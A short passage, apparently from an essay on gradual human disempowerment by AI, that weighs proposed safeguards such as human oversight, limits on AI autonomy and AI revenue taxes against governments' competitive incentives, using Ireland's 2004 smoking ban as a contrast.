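Kulveit and colleagues propose going further, with human oversight of critical decisions, limits on how much AI can own or do by itself, and taxes on AI revenue that support people's part in the economy. These measures would act directly on institutions, but the governments that would have to pass them are among those institutions, and they have reasons to want AI that did not apply to smoking. Governments also compete with each other. Ireland's 2004 smoking ban gave bar staff cleaner air whether or not other countries followed, but a state that slowed its army or tax office to preserve human judgement would be relying on its rivals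 to do the same.
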